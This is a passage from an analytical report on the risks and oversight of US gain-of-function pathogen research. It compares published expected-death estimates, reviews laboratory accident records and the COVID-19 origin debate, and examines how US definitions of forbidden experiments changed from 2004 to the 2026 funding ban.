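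Fouchier started from the same US records but noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He therefore put the rate of viral infection below one in 70,000 person-years and lowered that estimate further for each precaution. For the ten people with access to his facility, he expected less than one infection in a million years. He also lowered his estimate of the chance of onward spread, and concluded that an infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

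Fouchier did not calculate expected deaths. Combining his probabilities with the death tolls implied by Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs gives between 0.00004 and 0.05 deaths per laboratory-year, about 40 million times lower than their estimate. The table shows where that factor comes from. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed every step in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

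| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, for ten workers | 14 | A short record with no cases cannot establish a very low rate |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | Some credit is due, but the figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
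| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | They help only if someone notices the exposure |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, and only with prompt treatment |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the figure |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic strains | 2 | The experiments were meant to predict spread in people |

Their objection to the starting rate is based on a standard statistical rule. If no event occurs in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

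The two factors of 100, for quarantine and antiviral drugs, matter most. Without them, and with Fouchier's other figures unchanged, the interval falls from 33 billion years to 3.3 million, and expected deaths rise to between 0.4 and about 480 per laboratory-year. Both factors depend on noticing the infection in time. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot cut the risk more than tenfold, however strict it is. Missing an infection would also delay the antiviral drugs, so it's wrong to multiply the two factors as if the precautions failed independently.

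Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories can overstate the danger in an unusually careful one, but his precautions protect people inside his building. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014. In each, staff believed dangerous material was harmless and sent it out of a high-containment laboratory to people who had no reason to take precautions.

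Fouchier again noted that every ferret that caught the virus through the air had survived. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that only six ferrets had caught it that way, and that six survivors out of six are statistically consistent with a death rate of up to 46%.

### The Gryphon assessment

The US funding pause of 2014 led NIH to commission an independent study from Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm in Maryland. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Rocco Casagrande led the eight-month study, which produced a report of about a thousand pages.

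Gryphon mostly avoided the question that had divided Lipsitch and Fouchier by comparing an accident involving a modified virus with the same accident involving a natural strain. Nobody knows how often laboratory workers spill a sample, but the rate is presumably the same for both viruses, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results to the NSABB. A flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Only greater transmissibility among people raised the risk from bird flu. Greater transmissibility also raised the risk from the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, whose natural strains had a minimal chance of causing a pandemic. Many other changes made little difference, and adapting bird flu to other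 mammals could reduce the danger.

In a later talk to the National Academies, Casagrande showed how a reviewer could use the results. Suppose a project would make a recent seasonal flu strain unfamiliar to people's immune systems. The change makes an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape local control and could multiply global deaths by ten, so the risk rises 20- to 30-fold. That increase doesn't settle whether to fund the project, because if the original risk was tiny, the new one may be too.

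The choice of natural strain also affects the answer. Gryphon first compared modified pandemic viruses with the 1918 strain, which is so dangerous that few modifications made a virus look much worse by comparison. After the analysts accounted for immunity from the related 2009 pandemic virus, the 1957 strain replaced 1918 as the riskiest natural one. It was only about a tenth as deadly but would cause more than 100 times as many cases. When the 1957 strain was the baseline, an increase in lethality could raise the risk tenfold or more. The NSABB Working Group warned in *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that comparison with a high-risk strain can hide a serious danger and comparison with a low-risk one can exaggerate a small danger. The group also considered twofold differences too small to interpret.

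Casagrande thought much of the public disagreement was really about how much risk is acceptable, since no one had set a benchmark even for natural strains. He asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on a modified virus while paying for work on a natural one that posed more pandemic risk. Opponents of a ban can fairly raise this point, but it may equally be a reason to restrict work on the most dangerous natural strains.

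Gryphon could not measure absolute risk with any confidence because it found almost no data on how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, except for animal bites. For most other errors, the analysts had to borrow figures from other industries. They did offer a rough calculation in one section of the draft. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation examined that section in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015), which quotes Gryphon's estimate that if 100 influenza laboratories had three unreported infections in 20 years, they could start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

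Klotz then applied Gryphon's numbers to transmissible bird flu. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year. He multiplied this by 0.03, Gryphon's adjustment for the stricter containment of a SARS laboratory, and by 0.4%, Gryphon's estimate of the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic. If that pandemic killed 90 million people, the expected toll would be about 16 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz suspected the true figure was 50 times higher, because he believed Gryphon had included an unnecessary step between the first infection and global spread.

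| Basis of the estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's numbers | About 1 in 5.6 million | 16 |
| Fouchier's probabilities, with the death tolls from Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs | Less than 1 in 33 billion | 0.00004 to 0.05 |

All three rows leave out theft and deliberate release. Casagrande estimated that the danger would match that from accidents if someone secretly infected a member of the public with a laboratory virus only once every 50 to 200 years. Thieves don't report to the laboratory's clinic when they fall ill, so their infections are more likely to spread. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore doubled the accident risk to allow for misuse. It then multiplied the result by four to cover research outside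 the United States, which gave a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

### The accident record

Laboratory infections happen often enough to show that containment sometimes fails, but deaths and onward spread are much rarer. US laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which led to a death or a second case (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*).

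A worldwide review found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, which cites the review, attributes 69% of the incidents to procedural errors. Experience does not fully protect laboratory workers. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine infections, most of them in highly educated people who had worked with pathogens for years.

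Canada requires laboratories to report exposures, so its figures are better than most. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) counted 40 confirmed exposure incidents in 2022, or 3.8 for every 100 active licences, and two suspected infections. Elsewhere the record depends heavily on what laboratories choose to disclose. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes every earlier list of such events as incomplete.

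Three episodes come up repeatedly in the debate.

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus reappeared in people after two decades and spread around the world. It closely resembled strains from about 1950, whereas a virus circulating all that time would have changed a great deal. The most likely explanation is that someone had kept it in a freezer, but nobody has established whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a vaccine trial. Fouchier stressed that containment was limited in 1977 and that researchers then were deliberately giving people live influenza viruses. The case shows that research can start a global epidemic, but it is weak evidence of how often a modern high-containment laboratory would do so.

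The SARS virus escaped from laboratories several times after health authorities had contained the natural epidemic of 2003. Researchers caught it in Singapore and Taiwan that year, and the Taiwanese researcher worked at biosafety level 4, the highest level. Four more infections came from one laboratory in Beijing. In 2004 one of the Beijing researchers infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to others. Contact tracing and quarantine stopped the outbreak, but they might not stop influenza, because people can spread it before they feel ill.

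The US incidents of 2014 involved some of the country's best-equipped laboratories. Besides the anthrax shipment, CDC staff sent out a mild bird flu sample that they had accidentally contaminated with H5N1, and later mixed up live and inactivated samples of Ebola virus. At NIH, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody fell ill, so these incidents would all count as zero in a calculation based on infections.

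None of these accidents came from research that made a pathogen more dangerous. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence on such research in *High Risk Research* (2026) and found no source that identified an outbreak or illness definitively resulting from it. Relatively few laboratories have done such work, though, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it rarely causes illness.

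### The origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 could change the accident record more than all the other cases together. The virus first appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a large market that sold live wild animals and a leading institute that studies bat coronaviruses. It may have passed from animals to people, probably at or near the market, or it may have come from research, through an infection in the laboratory or during fieldwork.

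Supporters of a natural origin point out that many of the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and that swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and susceptible animals, though no one has found an infected animal from the market. Supporters of a research-related origin point to the institute's collection of bat viruses, its experiments on them, and China's refusal to share early records. No one has shown that the institute held SARS-CoV-2, or a virus close enough to have given rise to it, before the outbreak.

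Official assessments of the origin of the Covid-19 virus conflict. In a US intelligence report of June 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The Federal Bureau of Investigation favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy with low confidence. Almost all the agencies judged that the virus had not been genetically engineered. A Republican-led House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that a laboratory accident was the likely source, and in January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency came to favour a research-related origin, with low confidence. The World Health Organization's expert group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence supported a natural origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied information the group had requested.

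The eight experts GAO interviewed also disagreed. One said gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another thought a laboratory accident and a natural origin were both plausible.

If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the record of laboratory accidents would include millions more deaths. That alone would not show that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, since a worker could have caught an unmodified virus. Proof of a natural origin would not make risky experiments safe either. Policymakers should therefore weigh restrictions without waiting to learn the origin, which may never be known.

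### Benefits and safer alternatives

People who defend experiments on enhanced viruses usually claim that they improve surveillance of animal viruses, vaccines, and drugs. In GAO's interviews, seven of the eight experts agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. They disagreed partly about which experiments to count. One supporter cited growing the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells to test a vaccine, which is very different from making bird flu spread through the air.

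The strongest evidence of practical benefit comes from comparatively safe experiments. Casagrande found that making vaccine viruses grow better was essential to current flu vaccine production, and that nothing else could raise output in the near term. Developers of antiviral drugs also need to study how viruses become resistant, partly because regulators require the information. Coronavirus researchers need strains that make laboratory animals ill in the same way as people.

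The value of transmissibility experiments is harder to establish. Their defenders rely mainly on the surveillance argument that Kawaoka made in 2012. CDC has used findings from these experiments, for example when it sent teams to Cambodia after bird flu samples there showed worrying changes. Casagrande listed transmissibility studies among those with critical benefits for influenza, but found that other kinds of data contributed more to assessments of pandemic risk.

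Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the use of a finding in a decision does not prove that it improved the decision. Lipsitch argued in Scientific American that existing methods had never identified a strain as risky before it caused a pandemic. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, so a surveillance programme that relied on that sign could have focused on other strains.

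They also found a tension in Fouchier's argument. If viruses adapted to ferrets are usually harmless to people, the experiments are safer, but they are also a worse guide to human pandemics. If only one in four such viruses were dangerous to people, the risk estimate would fall by three quarters, though it would still be very large by Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. Health authorities who relied on the results would be tracking the wrong virus three times out of four.

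*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) takes its test of whether a benefit justifies a risk from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Under this test, an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that are large enough to offset the danger and that safer methods can't provide. Lipsitch and Inglesby added a test of cost, because money spent on enhanced viruses could instead pay for other virology, for surveillance, or for vaccines that work against many strains. On this test, a funder should compare two whole programmes, one with the risky experiments and one without. The hope of an unforeseen discovery doesn't favour either programme, because safer research also produces surprises.

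Some alternatives, such as computer models and studies of isolated viral components, carry almost no risk of infection. Others use weakened viruses. None can fully replace an experiment on a live virus for finding out whether that virus can spread between mammals. A ban would therefore leave some questions unanswered, and its supporters have to argue that the answers are not worth the danger.

The NSABB Working Group noted that Gryphon did not estimate how likely each benefit was, so nobody could compare its benefits directly with its risks. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends heavily on the risk estimate, as a rough calculation shows. Fouchier put the interval between natural influenza pandemics at about 30 years. If each killed a million people, the average would be about 33,000 deaths a year. At Klotz's figure of 16 expected deaths, one laboratory's work would have to prevent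 about 0.05% of those deaths to offset its risk. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower bound of 2,000, it would have to prevent 6%. At their upper bound, even preventing all of them would not be enough. Assuming deadlier natural pandemics would make the research easier to justify.

### Precaution when the numbers are unreliable

With estimates this far apart, many people turn to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify failing to take cost-effective measures against it. Governments adopted a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. The weak form would support better containment and reporting, and perhaps a temporary halt, but it still allows the drawbacks of such measures to be weighed.

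The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under it, virologists could not make a more transmissible virus until they had shown that doing so was safe. No one can prove that about a virus that does not yet exist, so in practice this amounts to a ban.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the ban itself. A ban on research may delay a vaccine, and people may die as a result, so the principle would prohibit both the research and the ban. Sunstein argued that people can follow the principle only by ignoring some of the risks, usually the less vivid ones. The virologist Michael Imperiale and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall raised a related concern about the US funding pause in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function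 (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens* (2014), which called pauses "blunt instruments" that could have unintended consequences.

The usual reply is that wrongly halting an experiment is easier to correct than wrongly allowing one, because a funder can allow the experiment next year but no one can recall a virus once it has spread around the world. Sunstein accepted part of this argument and proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Under it, it can be reasonable to give up more to avoid the worst case, as long as the precaution does not create comparable dangers.

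Irreversibility alone does not settle whether to halt research, because the death of a patient who needed a delayed drug is also irreversible. The argument is strongest for a short halt on a few experiments whose benefits are distant or doubtful. It weakens as a halt grows longer or extends to vaccine work, because the harm from delay accumulates and affects identifiable projects. Research can also be restricted without being banned. *A Plea for Caution*, a 2012 essay on the ferret experiments, proposed at a minimum confining such research to a few level 4 laboratories and requiring each project to have considerable potential to help prevent a future pandemic.

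## Defining which experiments are forbidden

No funder can estimate expected deaths for every grant application, so governments write definitions that researchers can check their own plans against. The US government adopted four main definitions between 2012 and 2026. Much of their wording comes from a list of seven types of experiment that a scientific committee said in 2004 should get extra review. In 2026 the government based a ban on a version of that list, so a loosely worded entry can now end a project instead of just adding paperwork.

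### Lists and outcomes

A ban or pause can define forbidden experiments by the agent they use, such as Ebola virus, or by their outcome, such as a virus that spreads more easily.

A list of agents is easy to apply because a safety officer can check it against the contents of a freezer, and a second officer will get the same answer. But a list leaves out whatever its drafters failed to foresee. Nobody could have listed SARS-CoV-2 before 2020. A list also takes no account of what researchers do with an agent, so on its own it would cover a harmless test of an anthrax vaccine and miss an attempt to make an ordinary virus lethal.

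A definition by outcome covers organisms that nobody has listed or even discovered. But someone has to apply it before the experiment, when the outcome is still unknown. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discerning dangerous gain of function* that even the genome of a new bat coronavirus does not reveal whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. Outcome definitions also tend to include ordinary work. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, even growing cells in a dish gives them a chance to mutate and gain some function. The article suggested focusing on four abilities that a pathogen might gain: infecting new hosts, spreading more easily, causing worse disease and escaping medical countermeasures.

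Godbold and colleagues also collected evidence on what lists miss. They found 20,099 papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Over 73% concerned mutations in mostly human genes and mentioned no microbe. After several rounds of sorting, and excluding studies of drug resistance, 15 experimental papers appeared to involve dangerous gain of function as judged by the seven outcomes in US policy. Twelve of them dealt with bacteria or viruses that were not select agents, so a list of select agents would have missed them. The count doesn't show that these experiments should have been stopped, because the group sorted papers by outcome without assessing how much harm each result could do to society.

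Searching for the phrase "gain of function" works badly too. The same group knew of 62 papers in which researchers had given one microbe a harmful ability found in another, but only a dozen used the phrase in the title or abstract.

### The seven experiments of 2004 and the 15 agents of 2012

The US National Research Council set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider how terrorists might exploit biology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), asked for expert review before researchers carried out or published experiments that would:

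1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make an agent resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen more transmissible;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
6. help an agent to escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The government's March 2012 policy listed specific agents, which the Fink committee had not done. The policy covered a project only if it met three conditions. The project had to use one of 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, highly pathogenic bird flu, the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax, and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. It had to be reasonably expected to produce at least one of seven effects. Its results also had to be open enough to misuse to count as dual use research of concern (DURC).

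The seven effects were a revised version of Fink's. The drafters dropped weaponisation as a separate entry and added an agent's stability and ability to disperse, experiments that make a host population more susceptible, and experiments that recreate an eradicated or extinct agent. Under their revision, an experiment that defeated immunity or a vaccine counted only if it lacked "clinical or agricultural justification".

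Research that met the definition was reviewed and might also need a plan to reduce the risk. When the policy came out, FAS (2012) explained that the government could classify the research or end its funding if milder measures were inadequate.

### Pandemic potential in 2017

The 2017 review framework replaced the list with a description. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be "likely highly transmissible", likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and "likely highly virulent". It counted as enhanced if researchers had made it more transmissible or more virulent. Strains found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous, and the framework also exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

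This definition could cover a virus that nobody had listed, but only if reviewers already thought it likely to be very dangerous, so a virus of unknown danger could escape review. Critics' main example, according to Reason, is the experiments on SARS-like bat coronaviruses that NIH helped fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The government panel responsible for reviewing research on enhanced pathogens never examined these experiments. NIH told members of Congress in 2021 that the work had not met the definition because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. Critics thought this uncertainty was a reason to review the experiments.

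In 2023 GAO recommended that the health department adopt standard terms so that its reviewers would identify such projects consistently. The department had not done so by December 2025.

### The two categories of 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined both approaches. Category 1 kept the 2012 structure of listed agents, listed outcomes and a judgement about misuse, but expanded the lists from 15 agents to more than 100 and from seven outcomes to nine. This raised the number of possible agent-outcome pairings from 105 to more than 900. In *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, West and Bohn (2025) warned universities to expect substantially more projects to need at least an initial review.

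Category 2 dealt with pandemics and had no list of pathogens. It dropped both uses of "highly" from the 2017 definition, so a pathogen qualified if it would probably spread uncontrollably and cause "moderate to severe disease". It also applied regardless of which organism the researchers started with, which closed the gap for viruses not yet known to be dangerous. The outcomes it covered were greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, and making or using an extinct pathogen with pandemic potential. The drafters avoided the phrase "gain of function", which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described as somewhat vague.

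Two features made the policy easier to apply. It defined a "reasonably anticipated" outcome as one that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". It also described work that would typically fall outside Category 2, including basic surveillance, vaccine testing, and developing antibody treatments for viruses already circulating in people.

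The final rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Even so, Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had estimated such a high expected death toll from this research, gave them an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quote him calling the policy "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance". President Trump ordered the policy replaced on 5 May 2025, the day before it was to take effect, so there is no record of how well the two categories would have worked.

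### The definition of 2026

The May 2025 order began its definition with a sentence about research that enhances an agent's "pathogenicity" or increases its transmissibility, then listed outcomes. The University of Maine passed that sentence on to its researchers. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts told *Science* the order's wording was vague and overly broad. The July 2026 policy keeps the list and explains more of the terms.

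Under the United States Government policy, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research must pass two tests. It "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

1. making the agent more harmful (a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms);
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
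3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or helping it to evade detection;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing the hosts or tissues that the agent infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

These closely follow the 2012 effects, but the agents and the consequences have changed.

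| | 2004 report | 2012 policy | 2024, Category 1 | 2024, Category 2 | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | No list | 15 | More than 100 | Any with pandemic potential | Any |
| More harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes | In humans | Yes |
| Defeats vaccines or immunity | Vaccines | Unless justified | Yes | In humans | Yes |
| Resists drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evades detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
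| Spreads more easily | Yes | Yes | Yes | In humans | Yes |
| Infects different hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it then spreads better among people | Yes |
| Makes hosts more susceptible | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recreates an extinct agent | No | Yes | No | If it has pandemic potential | Yes |
| Result | Review | Review | Review | Higher-level review | Funding ban |

The 2026 policy defines "biological agent" broadly to include any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials, so a mould that rots fruit qualifies. Because this first test is so broad, the policy relies mostly on the second test, which concerns harm to society, to sort experiments.

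The policy describes "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with "substantially negative effects" on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects in several sectors can together qualify, and the harm may come from published information as well as from an escaped organism. The policy sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. It also does not state how probable the harm must be, only that the research must be of a kind that "could" cause it.

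A second category, potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially" have one of the outcomes and could do the same kind of harm. The government may pay for it if a federal review body finds that it is not DGOF research. The 2026 policy reuses the phrase "non-trivial likelihood" from 2024 to explain when research "has the potential" for an outcome. The definition of potential DGOF research says "could potentially" instead, but the drafters presumably meant the same threshold.

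The policy therefore bans experiments with a substantial risk of the outcome, requires review when the likelihood is non-trivial, and does neither when experts think the outcome highly unlikely. It never explains what makes a risk "substantial". If experts saw a 5% chance that a virus would become more transmissible, reviewers could call that substantial, non-trivial or highly unlikely without misreading the text.

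Another passage makes the distinction between forbidden and permitted research even less clear. Researchers with a potential DGOF project must submit a risk mitigation plan, but under the policy that plan must not be a way of allowing potential DGOF research to go ahead. The sensible interpretation is that they should redesign the experiment until the danger is gone. If so, the government would seldom fund potential DGOF research as first proposed, even though it lists such research as permissible after review.

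### Four projects under three definitions

Four hypothetical experiments show the differences. One team selects drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to learn how resistance arises. A second adapts a respiratory virus to mice in order to test vaccines in them; the virus is on neither the 2012 nor the 2024 list. A third reconstructs the 1918 influenza virus, and a fourth measures the antibodies that vaccinated volunteers make against a common virus.

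| Project | 2012 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis | Outside, because tuberculosis is not one of the 15 agents | Outside, because Category 1 exempts tuberculosis and Category 2 does not count drug resistance | Meets outcome 3; a ban depends on the harm to society |
| Virus adapted to mice | Outside, because the virus is not on the list | Outside Category 1, and typically outside Category 2 | Meets outcome 5; a ban depends on the harm to society |
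| 1918 influenza virus | Review, if someone could misuse the results | Category 2 review | Meets outcome 7; almost certainly banned |
| Antibodies in volunteers | Outside | Outside | Outside on a plain reading, but with no written exemption |

The tuberculosis project shows how much the change matters. The team sets out to produce resistance, so the project meets the first test and the decision depends on the second. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, which suggests that an escape would not overwhelm a health system. A strain that resisted the main drugs would be harder to control, but patients already carry such strains. The policy does not specify whether reviewers should compare the laboratory strain with those or with ordinary tuberculosis, and the answer could depend on the comparison, as it did in Gryphon's risk assessment.

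This question currently affects about 20 research groups. Roughly half of the 40 projects NIH suspended in 2025 involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of *Science*'s report on the new policy.

In the mouse project, the virus has clearly gained a host. Outcome 5 covers any host, whereas Category 2 of the 2024 policy counted only changes that matter in humans. A virus that has adapted to mice may well be less dangerous to people, as Gryphon found for bird flu adapted to other mammals. If nobody knows how the change affects people, the project probably belongs in the potential DGOF category and needs a federal review. The 2024 policy would also have required a review if the virus had been on the Category 1 list and the results were open to misuse.

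The 1918 virus is the easiest case, because it once killed tens of millions of people. Other extinct agents are less clear. An extinct virus of a garden plant, for example, would meet outcome 7 but might threaten nothing important. Outcome 7 also leaves a gap, because it mentions only "generating or reconstituting" extinct pathogens, while the 2024 policy also covered their use and transfer. A laboratory that already holds the 1918 virus could therefore argue that studying it is allowed, as long as the study has none of the other six outcomes.

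The antibody study enhances no agent, so it should fall outside all three definitions. But 虎嗅网 reports that NIH's 2025 suspensions included projects on antibodies against deadly viruses, even though those projects did not work with the pathogens directly. Officials were applying the 2025 order, so the cases don't settle what the 2026 text means, but they show that a project may be suspended even if a plain reading of the rules would allow it. The exemptions in the 2024 policy would have been useful here. If the team also studied how a virus might escape the antibodies, that work could meet outcome 2 or 3.

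### A ban that depends on medical benefit

The 2026 policy opens by saying that the benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do it "in any circumstance". Its main example is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Yet a footnote to the definition says that some research will help to develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences".

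Suppose reviewers expect an experiment to save 1,000 lives by leading to a new drug, and to cause 100 deaths on average because of a small chance of an epidemic. If the definition depends on harm alone, the experiment is DGOF research and the government cannot fund it. If the definition requires reviewers to weigh the benefit too, the experiment is not DGOF research. The ban then has no formal exceptions, but reviewers must compare risks and benefits to decide whether it applies.

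The second reading fits the text better. The footnote is attached to the words "significant negative societal consequences", inside the definition, and the policy states elsewhere that it will not prohibit the development of "essential medical products". The drafters also had a practical reason to allow for benefits, because the seven outcomes could otherwise cover the drug-resistance studies that regulators require before they approve an antiviral.

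The drawback is that almost anyone who studies a pathogen can claim to be helping develop a vaccine or drug. The policy does not specify how likely or how large the benefit must be, or whether researchers must first rule out a safer way to obtain it, as Lipsitch and Galvani's test would require. Reviewers could approve most projects on this basis or hardly any, depending on how strict they are.

The footnote is narrow in that it mentions only medical countermeasures, so a reviewer could decide that better surveillance of wild bird flu, the main benefit claimed for the ferret experiments, does not count. The 2012 policy's exception for "clinical or agricultural justification" was even narrower because it applied to only one effect. At that time, a mistake about the exception would usually have led, at worst, to an unnecessary review.

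### Too vague, too broad or too narrow

The government describes the new definition as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the old frameworks started from a limited list of pathogens, while the new one starts from the possible consequences of the research. NIH's director stressed in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy contained the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research.

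There is a good case for dropping the lists. The twelve papers on unlisted microbes and the dispute over the Wuhan experiments suggest that dangerous work can fall outside a definition based on known threats. Researchers also can't avoid the 2026 definition by choosing a close relative of a listed virus.

Critics object mainly to the wording that replaced the lists. The American Society for Microbiology, which supports oversight of pathogen research, called the difference between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written". It is plainly right about this, because the difference depends on the undefined word "substantial". ASM (2026) also complained that the definitions are broad while the penalties are high. The society predicts that the ban will weaken preparedness for outbreaks, which is harder to judge before reviewers have made any decisions. Allen Segal, its chief strategy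 officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research".

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was harsher. The *Science* excerpt in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch and unnamed "others" who are "more critical". The Chinese translation identifies Gronvall as the critic who thought the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. She argued that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The potential DGOF category partly addresses this objection, since it gives uncertain projects a route to approval. But research also counts as DGOF if it unexpectedly "achieves" a listed outcome, and the team must then stop and report it.

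Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The four projects above support his view. Depending on how a reviewer interprets "substantial" and weighs medical benefit, the same text could stop a low-risk tuberculosis study or approve an experiment much like the ones that started the controversy.

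Part of this disagreement would remain under any definition based on outcomes. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary of Godbold's study by a longtime collaborator of several of its authors, describes a small test in which three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years' experience, judged 22 published papers on viruses. They agreed that nine were dangerous gain of function and that six were not, but split on the other seven. They knew the results of the research they were judging. Reviewers of a proposal have to predict the results, and under the 2026 policy they must also judge the harm to society, so they may well disagree more often.

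Godbold and colleagues think a catalogue of what particular genes do to a host would let reviewers ask about known functions instead of arguing over labels. They accept that it could not predict how a whole organism would behave in an epidemic. A simpler remedy is to keep the definition based on outcomes and add worked examples and a list of exempt research, as the 2024 policy and its guidance did. That would help the tuberculosis and antibody researchers without allowing a dangerous experiment merely because its virus is new.

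The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to publish guidance. Late that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, recorded no such guidance from NIH and advised institutions to keep monitoring. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the projects NIH identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until it sets its own requirements.

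## Stopping research by withholding public money

The definition of July 2026 has force because researchers who ignore it can lose their grants. Most US restrictions on pathogen research since 2012 have worked through grants, usually by requiring a review before the money is paid. Twice, in October 2014 and May 2025, the government went further and stopped paying for a whole class of experiments, and the second halt led to the ban.

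### Why governments act through funders

A funder can write a safety rule into the terms of a grant without a vote in Congress. NIH (2026) describes its recombinant DNA rules as "a term and condition of award", and its proposed biosafety policy would have the same status.

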